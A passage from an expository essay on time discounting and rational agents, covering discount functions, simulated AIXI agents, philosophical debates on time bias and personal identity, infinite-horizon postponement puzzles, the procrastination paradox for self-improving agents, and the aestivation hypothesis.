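Hutter recommends the quadratic weights in the third row, partly because they don't require choosing a timescale in advance. He adds that a person aged k probably doesn't plan much more than k years ahead either.

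These weights reverse PhilGoetz's conclusion. If years are counted from the start of the expansion, the growth in the number of stars almost exactly cancels the fall in weight, so each of the first few thousand years has about the same value. The first century then accounts for about 0.2% of the total value, compared with 97% under exponential discounting. An agent with either set of weights discounts the future and is perfectly consistent.

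However, somebody still has to choose the date from which the agent counts. An agent with quadratic weights that started in 2000 gives the year 2200 about a quarter of the weight of 2100. An otherwise identical agent that started in 2090 gives 2200 less than a hundredth of the weight of 2100. The two would disagree about how much to save during the 2100s, although each one's preferences would stay consistent over time.

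Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) compared several of these discounts in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, using AIXIjs, a web-based platform for simulating simple agents. The agent knew its environment completely. At each step it could collect 4 points immediately or follow a path that paid 1,000 points after six steps. In runs of 200 steps, exponential discounters with a factor of 0.4 or less always took the 4 points and finished with 792. Those with a factor of 0.6 or more always followed the path and finished with 33,000. No agent in either group departed from a plan it had just made.

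Of the hyperbolic discounters, only the one with κ = 1.8 was inconsistent. At every step it planned to take the 4 points now and start on the path next time, so it never started. An agent with power weights took the small reward for about 100 steps, then switched back and forth, and finally kept to the path, earning 15,412 points in total.

These runs illustrate the theory better than they test it. Under the paper's formulas, 1,000 points six steps away should have outweighed the small rewards in every hyperbolic and power run. A larger κ should also make an agent less patient, but Lamont and colleagues report that the agents with κ above 1.8 were the far-sighted ones. Perhaps the program used different formulas, or its planning method, which only samples possible futures, made mistakes.

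### Is it irrational to favour the near?

An agent can be consistent and still have foolish preferences. Many philosophers think that caring less about later times is a mistake in itself. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick held that a mere difference in time is not a good reason to care more about one moment than another. The economist A. C. Pigou blamed the habit on a defect in our "telescopic faculty", which makes later pleasures look smaller than they are.

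Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds most of the arguments on both sides weak. He considers only how people feel about their own pleasures and pains. His test case is a man called Garfield, who minds pain on Mondays more than pain on other days, although it feels the same. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. This preference looks plainly irrational, but it is surprisingly hard to say why.

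The main argument against caring less about later times, which the philosopher Meghan Sullivan developed in 2018, is that rational preferences ignore arbitrary differences. A difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another, and the day on which a pain occurs seems arbitrary in this sense. The same reasoning applies to preferring a pleasure today to a larger one next year.

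Followers of David Hume reply that basic preferences don't need reasons. They think a preference is open to rational criticism only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with other preferences, and Garfield's does neither. A more moderate reply is that there can be reasons for preferences, but it isn't irrational to have a preference without one. A third is that if it is good for people to get what they want, Garfield's dislike of Monday pain is itself a reason for him to avoid it. Podgorski doesn't choose between these views, but the argument from arbitrariness works only if all of them are wrong.

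Another argument, from prudence, is that taking a small pleasure now over a larger one later is irrational because it makes one's own life worse overall. But people who give up some of their own welfare for their children or for a work of art aren't irrational, so reason can't require everyone to put their own welfare first. If reason requires only that people care about their own welfare to some extent, Garfield can do that and still dislike Mondays. Podgorski concludes that the argument from prudence adds nothing to the one from arbitrariness.

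The argument from exploitation tries to avoid any claim about what is worth wanting. In Podgorski's example, an agent on Monday values pleasure on Tuesday at 50% of its full value, and discounts pleasure on Wednesday by a further third. If it is due to receive 6 units on Tuesday, it will pay a small fee to swap them for 10 on Wednesday. On Tuesday it discounts Wednesday by 50%, so the 10 units are now worth only 5 to it, and it pays another fee to swap back, leaving it with the original 6 units after paying two fees.

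This argument's weakness is that it assumes the agent will discount on Tuesday just as it did on Monday. If the agent becomes more patient overnight and discounts Wednesday by only a third, it keeps to its first choice and nobody can exploit it. Agents with power weights become more patient in this way as they age. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that how long someone has lived should not affect how much they care about a future delay. Podgorski answers that one need only claim that an agent may change in this way without being irrational.

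An agent that is open to exploitation is also not necessarily irrational. A person who cares most about a career at 25 and most about their children at 40 can pay to make a trade and later pay to undo it, and few people would call that irrational. Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden add that the agent never controls both trades at once. If it did, it would accept the first and refuse the second.

The case for thinking that a rational agent *must* favour earlier times is no better. Podgorski knows of only one serious attempt to show that rationality requires a preference tied to dates, by Bradley Saad. Saad's argument relies on a theory of time in which past events still exist and future ones do not exist yet. An earlier pleasure will then have existed for longer, and Saad suggests that this makes it more valuable. But a pleasure that lasted an hour contains an hour of pleasure however long ago it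 happened, so existing for longer does not add to its value.

The question is simpler for an agent with a fixed utility function than it is for people. Such an agent never reverses a preference merely because time has passed, so nobody can exploit it in the way described. If its weights depend on dates, it is in Garfield's position, and only the argument from arbitrariness counts against it. That argument has intuitive force, but it depends on a theory of reasons that is not part of expected utility theory. The agent can be consistent whether it cares less about later times or cares about all times equally.

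The moral case against discounting is stronger, because it concerns other people. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, who worked out how much a nation should save, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Yudkowsky compared it to racial discrimination. He pointed out that at a discount of 5% a year, sparing one person from torture today would be worth the torture of about 169 people a century later. The same rate would make one person in 1600 worth over a billion people in 2008. Hardly anyone accepts this, which suggests that hardly anyone discounts other people's lives at 5% a year just because they come later.

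This also helps to answer PhilGoetz's question about why Yudkowsky argued against discounting if rational agents may care about whatever they want. A person can think a preference is rationally permitted and still argue that nobody should have it or build it into a machine.

### Discounting for practical reasons

Most everyday discounting is instrumental, meaning that it serves some further aim, whereas pure time preference is intrinsic. Even somebody who cares about all times equally should prefer to have money earlier if they can invest it at a profit, or to have a reward earlier if they may not live to collect it later. A constant hazard rate has exactly the same effect as an exponential discount.

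Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent cares less about later times or just wants resources early so that it can invest them. Suppose that investments double every ten years, and that two agents can each have 60 units of a resource now or 100 in ten years. The first has a pure time preference and gives the later 100 half weight, so it takes the 60. The second doesn't care about timing, but it also takes the 60, because it can invest them and have 120 in ten years. If investments stopped growing, the second agent would wait for the 100, while the first would still take the 60.

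PhilGoetz took his ten-year halving time from investors' returns and treated it as a measure of how much people care about the future. One commenter objected that investors may discount only because they have other uses for their money, and would stop if those opportunities disappeared. This is a serious problem for his calculation because he assumed that the speed of light limits growth to about t², and under that limit returns can't keep doubling every decade. An agent that discounted for the investors' reasons would become more patient as growth slowed, and might then care about the whole galaxy.

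Poor foresight can also look like impatience. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model an agent that is perfectly patient but can only estimate how good future events will be. Its estimates are right on average, and their random error has a variance that grows in proportion to the delay. A sensible agent trusts a noisy estimate less, and moves it towards the average value of events of that kind. The weight it puts on its own estimate of an event t years away is

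D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

where α is the variance of the error for one year of delay divided by the variance of the true values. This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, although the agent has no time preference. Discounting of a similar shape can also arise when an agent combines several preferences with different discount rates.

Suppose that events of some kind are worth zero on average and that α is 0.1. An event ten years away that will be worth 100 then appears, on average, to be worth 50. To a better forecaster, with an α of 0.01, it appears to be worth 91. The better forecaster will give up more for it now, so an observer who knew its true value would think that forecaster more patient.

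Such agents reverse their preferences much as the person choosing between $100 and $110 did, but they are not inconsistent, because they have learned something in the meantime. They also don't want to bind their future selves, who will be better informed. Gabaix and Laibson predict that people will seem more patient when they have more experience of a decision, more time to think about it, or greater intelligence.

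Some evidence fits this. Monkeys choosing between rewards in an abstract computer task seemed to discount by 10% per second, but discounted very little when the task resembled foraging. When researchers explained to older workers what they would gain by claiming state pensions later, early retirement fell by four percentage points within a year. Neither result shows that people have no pure time preference, and Gabaix and Laibson say that the two can coexist.

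The model also doesn't imply that agents neglect everything distant. Poor forecasters move their estimates towards the average for that kind of event, which need not be zero. If they expect most holidays to be worth 50, they will overrate a bad one that is still ten years away. They fail to respond to whatever makes a particular future event unusual.

A superintelligence that forecast much better than people would therefore seem more patient than they do, provided it had no pure time preference. Better forecasts wouldn't remove such a preference. A machine with PhilGoetz's weights might foresee an extinction in the year 500 in every detail and still give up almost nothing to prevent it.

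## Would an agent with no time preference ever stop saving?

An agent that gives every year the same weight has no reason to enjoy its resources early. If they grow while it saves them, it can always do better by saving a little longer, so XiXiDu's question about when anybody gets to enjoy life fully applies to it. Hutter gives a very simple example, with the same rising reward that Lattimore and Hutter's short-sighted agent kept putting off. An agent acts in numbered cycles and can collect the reward once, in any cycle it likes. In cycle k the reward is worth (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 in cycle 2 and gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it.

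An agent that lives for m cycles waits until cycle m to collect, so one that lives for 100 cycles gets 0.99. But if the agent lives forever, collecting in any cycle is worse than collecting in the next, so it waits forever and gets nothing, although it could have had an amount as close to 1 as it liked. Unlike the short-sighted agent, which failed because it kept revising its plan, the immortal agent fails even though it ranks the possible outcomes the same way in every cycle.

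Even a small risk of losing the reward makes the agent stop waiting. Suppose it has a 1% chance of losing the reward between each cycle and the next. Waiting from cycle k to cycle k + 1 multiplies the size of the reward by k²/(k² − 1) and the chance of getting it by 0.99. The product is above 1 when k is less than 10, exactly 1 when k is 10, and below 1 after that. The agent therefore collects in the tenth cycle (the eleventh would be equally good). In general, if the chance of loss per cycle is r, the agent collects at about cycle 1/√r.

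| Chance of loss per cycle | Cycle in which the agent collects | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.822 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.980 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.998 |
| None | never | 0 |

As the risk falls, the agent waits longer and its expected reward rises, but with no risk it waits forever and gets nothing. Risk makes the agent stop only because the gains from waiting shrink. If the reward doubled every cycle, the agent would never stop at a 1% risk per cycle, since each further cycle would multiply its expected reward by 1.98.

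Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes another agent that is closer to XiXiDu's worry. For every √l days it works without a break, it can take l days of holiday. Ten days of work earn 100 days off, and 100 days of work earn 10,000. Its best plan is to do all its work first. In a life of 110 days it works for 10 and rests for 100, and in a life of 10,100 days it works for only 100. A longer life therefore leaves a larger share for holiday, but an agent that lives forever keeps postponing the holiday and works for eternity. (Hutter gives this example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy".)

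Hutter points out that having the agent maximise its average reward instead of its total doesn't help, because no finite number of days can change an average over infinitely many. An agent that wastes its first million days and then does well has the same average as one that does well from the start. He was unsure how much the problem matters in practice. A large enough finite horizon might be good enough, or the choice of horizon might turn out to be a central issue for planning in any AI system.

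### Problems with no best option

In Hutter's first example, no option has the highest expected utility, just as there is no largest whole number. Whichever cycle the agent picks, a later one is better. Yet no option is worse than waiting forever.

Economists know the problem from models of someone eating a cake that never goes stale. Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, cite David Gale's 1967 result that a single eater who doesn't discount the future has no best plan. To see why, suppose the cake has size 1 and eating a slice of size c in a day is worth c/(1 + c), so each extra mouthful that day adds less than the one before. Eating the whole cake today is worth 1/2. Spreading it evenly over two days is worth 2/3, over three days 3/4, and over n days n/(n + 1). These are the same values as Hutter's reward.

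Uneven plans do no better, because whenever the slices on two days differ, the eater gains by evening them out. But the only way to eat equal slices every day forever is to eat nothing.

The philosopher John Pollock's 1983 version is about a wine called EverBetter, which keeps improving as long as it stays in the bottle. For an immortal owner, opening it tomorrow is always better than opening it today, but an owner who always waits for that reason will never drink it.

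The difficulty can disappear if another agent is eating the same cake. Mitra and Sorger show that two or more players who don't discount can reach an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, as long as the value of extra cake doesn't fall too quickly. For example, if two players each value a slice of size c at c^(2/3), their equations imply that each eats about 38% of the remaining cake each period. Together they eat 76% of the cake in the first period and almost 99% within three.

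Neither player is impatient, but saving is a poor investment because the other player will take 38% of whatever is left. If each instead took only 10% of the remaining cake per period, each would get about 83% more total value. An agent with no time preference may therefore spend quickly if it has rivals for the same resources, but a sole owner doesn't have this reason to start spending quickly.

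### How the agent could stop

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a case in which the sacrifice is explicit. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. God makes the same offer every evening after that, and the man always accepts. He therefore spends eternity in Hell, while the number of days in Heaven he is owed keeps growing.

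Arntzenius and colleagues point out that he judges each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. That is a mistake, but correcting it doesn't solve Hutter's problem. Even if Hutter's agent can predict its own choices, it has a reason to depart from whatever it predicts. If it expects to wait forever, it should collect now, because something is better than nothing. But by the same reasoning it would collect in the next cycle, when the reward is larger, so it should wait.

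One answer is to settle for a result that is good enough. If somebody can choose any finite lifespan, and the value of a longer life approaches a ceiling, Arntzenius and colleagues suggest picking a very large number. Hutter's agent could do the same by collecting in cycle 100, which gets it within 1% of the upper limit. This advice fails if value grows without limit, because then no number is close to the top, and one can only say that a longer life is better than a shorter one. An agent that settles for cycle 100 has also stopped maximising, since it could get more by waiting another cycle.

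Another answer is to commit to a stopping date. In an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden, which she would like even less than going hungry. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. She can stay in the Garden if she can bind herself to stop after the first million pieces, but if she only resolves to stop there, she will have as good a reason to take the next piece as she had to take the first.

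Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve can't bind herself, and is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. She then loses the Garden, which they attribute to her inability to bind herself rather than to irrationality. People usually want to bind themselves because they expect their values to change, as Ulysses did when he sailed towards the Sirens, but Eve needs to do so even though her values stay the same. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) rejects this defence of standard decision theory and argues that the defence has surprising implications for other disputes about how to choose. On either view, an agent that can't commit itself does worse in these cases than one that can.

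Eve's commitment also has to be extremely reliable. If she had an independent chance of even one in ten million of giving in at each later piece, she would almost certainly give in infinitely often. Hutter's agent, however, would benefit from lapses. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of collecting by accident in each cycle, it would almost certainly collect eventually, and on average it would get more than 99.99% of the maximum, far more than a perfectly reliable agent would get. An agent could exploit this deliberately by letting a random device decide when to stop, but there is no best choice of odds for the device either.

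The remaining answer is to let value saturate, so that waiting longer eventually adds nothing. A ceiling on utility isn't enough. Hutter's reward never exceeds 1, but the agent still waits forever because each cycle brings the reward a little closer to 1. If the agent regarded all rewards of 0.95 or more as equally good, collecting at cycle 20 would be one of its best options. But it would be equally happy to collect at cycle 20 million, so it would need some small risk or penalty for delay to make it collect promptly.

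### Leaving the task to a successor

An agent can also put something off forever even when it gains nothing by waiting. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, studied this as the procrastination paradox. They were interested in machines that rewrite their own programs. Such a machine has to decide whether to trust its next version. That version may be more intelligent, so the machine can't predict its actions in detail.

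Suppose a machine has to ensure that somebody presses a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. It can press the button itself or leave the job to its successor, and it leaves the job only if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor will either press the button or prove that a later version will press it.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
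3. The button will therefore get pressed even if this version does nothing.

The machine doesn't press the button because it relies on the next version to do so. Every later version reasons the same way, and since there is no last version, none of them ever presses it. If there were a final version, it would have to press the button, and the others could safely rely on it.

Pressing the button in any cycle would be a best option here, whereas the problem of the ever-improving wine has no best option. The agent's mistake is to trust its successors too much, but trusting them less creates a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that, in one model based on formal logic, simple approaches either let the agent procrastinate forever or prevent it from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself.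 They call the second failure the Löbian obstacle.

The name comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. He showed that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. So a machine that reasons within a consistent system can't prove that a successor using the same system will always be right.

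*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes one way around this, which is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to prove theorems. This is safe, but it removes much of the reason to have a successor. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid Löb's obstacle by changing the standard assumptions.

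Another idea is to give each version a different system, which proves the soundness of only the next version's system. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless series of this kind in *The Procrastination Paradox*. If every system includes ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then none of them correctly describes the ordinary counting numbers. Such a system may contain no contradiction and still prove that somebody presses the button at some step, although nobody presses it at step 1, step 2 or any other step one could count to.

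A deadline would prevent this procrastination, and a small penalty for delay should too, because pressing the button now would then be better than leaving it for later. The results also concern agents that act only on formal proofs. An agent that estimated probabilities could notice that none of its predecessors had pressed the button and begin to doubt that its successors would.

### Waiting for a colder universe

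Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, consider a physical reason for a patient civilisation to wait. They suggest that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations are aestivating, or sleeping through the warm season, which here means the present age of the universe. On their account, a civilisation would first gather matter and energy and then lie dormant until computation took less energy.

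Their argument rests on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. A computer can in principle do most of its work without erasing anything, but it has to erase bits to correct errors and to clear memory. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule of energy would then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. By this calculation, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy, could power more computation in that era than the whole observable universe could now.

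Sandberg and colleagues recognise "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", but say that the minimum temperature avoids it, because a civilisation gains nothing by waiting once the universe stops getting colder. It might reasonably start sooner, after about 270 billion years, when the temperature falls to 10⁻⁸ kelvin and quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. Each unit of energy would then allow about 300 million times as much computation as it does today, a tiny fraction of the 10³⁰-fold gain from waiting for the minimum temperature.

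The minimum temperature determines when a civilisation should start computing, but not how fast it should use its energy. Computation produces heat, so a civilisation that computes quickly keeps itself warmer than its surroundings. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, as long as this waste heat sets the civilisation's temperature, using energy 16 times more slowly doubles the total number of erasures. As in the cake problem, slower is always better, although the gains eventually become negligible, and a civilisation that uses no energy computes nothing. Sandberg and colleagues solve this with a deadline. If matter decays, perhaps after 10³⁴ years or more, the civilisation should spread its energy use evenly over the time available.

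They also assume that a civilisation can act as a single agent. Its members may have different time preferences, so it needs enough coordination to stop the impatient ones from spending early. Otherwise it could end up like the two rivals who ate most of their cake in the first period.

However, the physics is doubtful. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a civilisation doesn't have to release its waste heat into space. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, from the computer to something else, and anything not already as disordered as possible can absorb it. A civilisation with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the resulting entropy into the cold object. It can continue until the two reach the same temperature. The number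 of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects initially were from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space.

The universe is full of objects at different temperatures, so a civilisation can compute now without reducing the total computation it can ever do. Sandberg and colleagues had noted that something other than energy could be used to erase information, but they thought that creating a suitable store of it would take work unless one already existed in nature. Bennett and colleagues reply that such stores already exist throughout the universe.

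They do find a narrow case in which waiting helps. Suppose a civilisation has used up every temperature difference within its own matter, and only the difference between that matter and the cooling background remains. If its matter is at 300 kelvin, waiting for the background to fall from 3 kelvin to 0.03 would let it erase about 106 times as many bits as it could by using the difference at once. If it instead used the difference at once, and then each small new difference as the background cooled, it would gain almost nothing from the later cooling.

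Even then, it could avoid waiting by building a container around some of the background radiation and putting its entropy there, where it could still recover the benefit later. It would have to wait only when it had no matter left for such containers. Bennett and colleagues add that their model, like the one they criticise, leaves out much of what happens in an expanding universe, so it is unclear whether waiting would help even in this case.

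They conclude that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including otherwise useless matter. A patient civilisation would therefore have plenty to do in the present era. If it could use its resources at any time without reducing the total, even a tiny risk of losing them would be a reason to start enjoying them early.

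## Is a person a single agent over time?

The calculations so far assume that the agent has one set of preferences for its whole existence. diegocaleiro denied that people do. He thought the person who spoke of "my expected utility" after the singularity had not asked what "my" referred to.

### Selves of different lengths

*Rationality versus Short Term Selves* quotes a commenter called Lukeprog, who imagined a real agent with the power to do whatever it believed would fulfil its desires. Such a person could change their diet and work out each morning. diegocaleiro answered that some parts of that person don't want to diet, and asked why "the agent" should mean the parts that would benefit. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

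1. Being the same person over time consists of continuities of memory, experience, character and so on. Once we know how far each of them holds, there is nothing more to know about whether it is the same person.
2. Each continuity has a degree. If we weight them by how much we care about each, we get a number between 0 and 1, which he calls self-relatedness.
3. Two moments ten seconds apart usually have a higher self-relatedness than two moments four months apart.
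4. A person is at once a being that lasts a second, one that lasts a year and perhaps one that lasts a thousand years. The shorter ones are more tightly unified, and so more fully "me".
5. These beings want different things, so maximising "my" utility over the longest span takes one side in a conflict, and that needs an argument.

He thought people differ in how they value selves of different lengths, and he didn't conclude that the short selves should always win. He asked only that readers remember that "rational" usually means "rational for selves above a certain length".

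The measure in step 2 depends on what a person already cares about. Suppose someone compares themselves now with themselves in twenty years and scores 0.3 for memory and 0.7 for character. Their self-relatedness is 0.5 if they weight the two equally, but 0.62 if they care four times as much about character. They can't use this number to decide how much to care about their later self, because they had to settle part of that question to calculate it.

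Step 4 has a bigger gap. A one-second self may be tightly unified, but so is every other one-second self in the same life, including next year's. If unity gave a self its claim, the child who eats two marshmallows in fifteen minutes would have as strong a claim as the child who eats one now, and two marshmallows are better than one. To justify eating one now, the objection needs a further premise that the choosing self owes more to the selves closest to it.

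*Prudence and Perdurance*, a philosophy paper that treats a person as a series of temporal parts, points out that an instantaneous part can't deliberate or act, because both take time. The paper also rejects the whole lifetime as the agent, because people want and believe too many contradictory things over a lifetime. It concludes that the agent is a short-lived cluster of parts, which it calls an agent-stage. This fits diegocaleiro's view fairly well, since the stage that decides about a marshmallow may last only a minute.

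The paper also discusses a complaint similar to his. Someone spends three months learning to swim in order to spend a month at the barrier reef. If that person contains a shorter-lived being, or stage, that exists only for those three months, the stage does all the work and never sees the reef. The paper replies that the stage takes up swimming for its own reasons, so the longer-lived person isn't forcing it to. This reply works well for a stage that wants to see the reef, but a boy of 13 who cares nothing about himself at 89 is a harder case. The paper argues that desires alone can still give him some reason to look after the old man, but allows that other reasons may outweigh it.

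### Parfit's discount

diegocaleiro took his view of identity from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, contrasts two views. On the Simple View, whether some future person is me is a separate fact, over and above every continuity between us, and the answer must be yes or no. On the Complex View, which Parfit held, a person resembles a nation. Once we know how far a nation's people, territory, culture and politics have continued, nothing is left to discover about whether it is still the same nation.

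Parfit used the Complex View to argue against the Equal Concern Claim, Sidgwick's view that a rational person should be equally concerned about all parts of their future. Parfit granted for the sake of argument that people must care about their own future, and that distance in time is no reason to care less. But the connections of memory, intention, character and taste between a person now and the same person later grow fewer and weaker over long periods. If an important relation holds to a lesser degree, he argued, "it is not irrational to think it less important". A person may therefore care less about the parts of their life to which they have weaker connections.

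Parfit accepted the obvious reply that every part of my future is equally mine, but thought this truth too shallow to support equal concern for every part. Similarly, all of a person's relatives are equally their relatives in the widest sense of the word, which includes distant cousins and, since all animals share ancestors, even birds. Nobody concludes from this that cousins and birds should inherit as much as the person's children.

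On Parfit's argument, people may discount their future but don't have to. He also said that his discount will seldom apply over the near future, because a person is not significantly more closely connected to themselves in five minutes than in five days, and perhaps no more closely than in five years. The discount therefore gives a child almost no justification for eating the marshmallow now instead of waiting, since the child is as closely connected to themselves in fifteen minutes as in ten seconds.

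Parfit's discount has more effect on people who hope to live for billions of years after a singularity. If a person's connections to their future self halved every fifty years, a good year five centuries from now would count about a thousandth as much to them as a good year today. One commenter on diegocaleiro's post suspected that our selves after the singularity may be related to us as we are to our ten-year-old selves. Another pointed out that someone can care about human flourishing without any idea of a long-term self, and may then care about the people of the far future whether or not they are one of them. Parfit's discount doesn't affect that kind of concern, because it applies only to what people want for themselves.

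### Does a closer relation bring a greater claim?

Even over fifty years, it isn't obvious why weaker connections to a future self should make that self's pain matter less, but the philosopher Jeff McMahan offers a case that supports the idea. A 20-year-old has a disease that will kill them within five years. A treatment would give them about sixty more good years, but it would erase all their memories and radically change their character and values. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking it would be rational, and he attributes this doubt to the patient's weak connection to the person who would exist afterward.

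Podgorski doesn't share the intuition, and thinks there are other explanations for it. The patient has projects to finish and people to spend time with, and the treatment would end both. A person can favour their current aims over aims they will acquire later without thinking that their later pleasures and pains count for less.

Podgorski tests the difference with a second case. Jekyll needs a painful operation next week and must also take a pill that will temporarily remove his memories and alter his personality. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two hours if he has it under the pill's effects. Podgorski thinks it is fairly clear that Jekyll should choose the one-hour operation. But someone who chose five years over sixty only because he was weakly connected to his later self would have to give that self less than a twelfth of the normal weight (5/60,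 if the years are equally good). At that weight, two hours of agony as the altered Jekyll would count for less than ten minutes, so Jekyll should choose the longer operation.

Psychological connections also don't always weaken with distance in time. Podgorski imagines someone about to go through a hormonal disruption that will change their personality for a week. They are more closely connected to who they will be in a month than to who they will be tomorrow, so Parfit's reasoning would allow them to care less about tomorrow than about next month. And people who don't share our beliefs or memories suffer as much as those who do, so we would think badly of anyone who discounted a stranger's pain on those grounds.

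A weaker version of the inference appeals to relationships instead of resemblance. LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?* notes that we usually owe more to our friends and children than to strangers, and suggests that we may also owe more to some of our own selves than to others. The philosopher Dale Dorsey defends a similar view. Podgorski replies that the usual reasons for favouring friends and family don't apply to our own selves. I may owe my parents gratitude for raising me, but my self of next week has done nothing for me that my self of 2050 has not. Dorsey can say that caring more about someone is itself a reason to favour them. But if "caring more" just means giving their interests extra weight, then anyone who favoured people with green eyes would be justified simply because they did so.

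So closeness is a poor reason to discount later pleasures and pains, but a better reason to give less weight to later projects. In Podgorski's example, a person who will one day love competitive underwater hockey may find it strange to have to train now, but will still want that later life to be pleasant.

Parfit also discussed the "present-aim theory", which The New York Review of Books describes as the view that it is rational to do whatever best achieves one's current aims, as opposed to the aims one may have later. On the rival self-interest theory, it is rational to make one's whole life go as well as possible. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that the self-interest theory is an unstable compromise, because on this theory people may favour themselves over others but may not favour the present over other times, and it is hard to find a principle that supports the first without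 also supporting the second. Sidgwick had raised the problem a century earlier when he asked why, if the self is only a series of feelings, one part of the series should care more about another part of it than about any other series.

The present-aim theory doesn't favour immediate rewards, though, because a present aim can concern the distant future. The person who devoted all their willpower to the singularity was following the theory if that was what they most wanted at the time. An agent with a fixed utility function acts on the same aims at every moment, so its earlier and later selves don't conflict.

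### Rationality one moment at a time

Some philosophers go further and deny that a person has any special rational duty to their past and future selves. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden argues that what a person ought to think at one time doesn't depend directly on what they think at other times. He also argues that a person's beliefs about their own past or future attitudes play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

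Hedden begins with a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Frank looks irrational, while a conference full of physicists who hold the same range of views does not. Hedden attributes this difference to evidence rather than to Frank's being one person. The physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, but if they all had the same evidence, as Frank does throughout the day, they too would have to agree to be rational.

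He gives two arguments for this. In the first, a machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers dispute whether either copy is the same person as the traveller, but we can work out what the Los Angeles copy should believe without settling that, because we only need to know what evidence she has. The second argument is that being rational means thinking sensibly given one's own perspective, which consists of one's present state of mind. What a person thought last year matters only if it has left some trace there.

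That paper is about belief, but Hedden extends the view to action in a later book, and Sarah Moss has defended a similar position. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Reasons Without Persons*, Hedden counts present desires about the future and excludes only desires the person doesn't have yet. On this view, a child who now prefers two marshmallows later to one now ought to wait.

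The review's main example is a student who wants a degree but never graduates because she wants to study medicine one day, journalism the next and biology after that. Hedden thinks he can explain what is wrong with her at each moment, because her choice of subject conflicts with her wish for a degree. The reviewer doubts this, since on any given day her desire to study a particular subject is compatible with wanting a degree. The reviewer suspects that she may be indecisive rather than irrational. Hedden could then keep his theory, but he would have to give up his verdict that she is irrational.

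Others take examples like this to show that rationality includes some diachronic requirements, meaning requirements that apply across time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* counts a requirement as irreducibly diachronic if someone can break it without breaking any requirement that applies at a single time. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, argues that the rules of reasoning meet this test. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes a rule that people should fill in the details of their partial plans, which the student never does.

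diegocaleiro's position differs from Hedden's first principle in one respect. He needs several selves who exist at the *same* time and want different things, whereas the principle concerns selves at different times. But Hedden, in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, also argues that even at one time there are "vastly more agents than we might have thought". It is irrational for one agent to believe something and its opposite, but not for two agents to disagree, and in some cases we can't tell whether we are looking at one agent or two. If he is right, a person who both wants and doesn't want to diet may not be inconsistent. That leaves open which of these agents should have its way.

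### Why plan?

Successive selves with their own interests can still cooperate, and the psychologist George Ainslie explains how in *Breakdown of Will*. He starts from the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting causes, and describes the result as "limited warfare among successive selves" (quoted in *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, a LessWrong post about the book). For example, an alcoholic who moves to a town where no shop sells alcohol is acting against a later self. diegocaleiro called the book half the story because it covers conflict between moments but not between selves that last for different lengths of time.

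Resolutions are a less drastic method of self-control. Suppose staying up to read is worth 6 to somebody tonight, and feeling rested is worth 10 tomorrow. They divide the value of anything by 1 plus the delay in days, so tomorrow's 10 is worth 5 now, and they stay up. But if they regard tonight's choice as deciding what they will do on later nights too, they compare the total discounted value of staying up on all those nights with the total for going to bed on time.

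| Nights the choice decides | Staying up | Going to bed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 17.2 |

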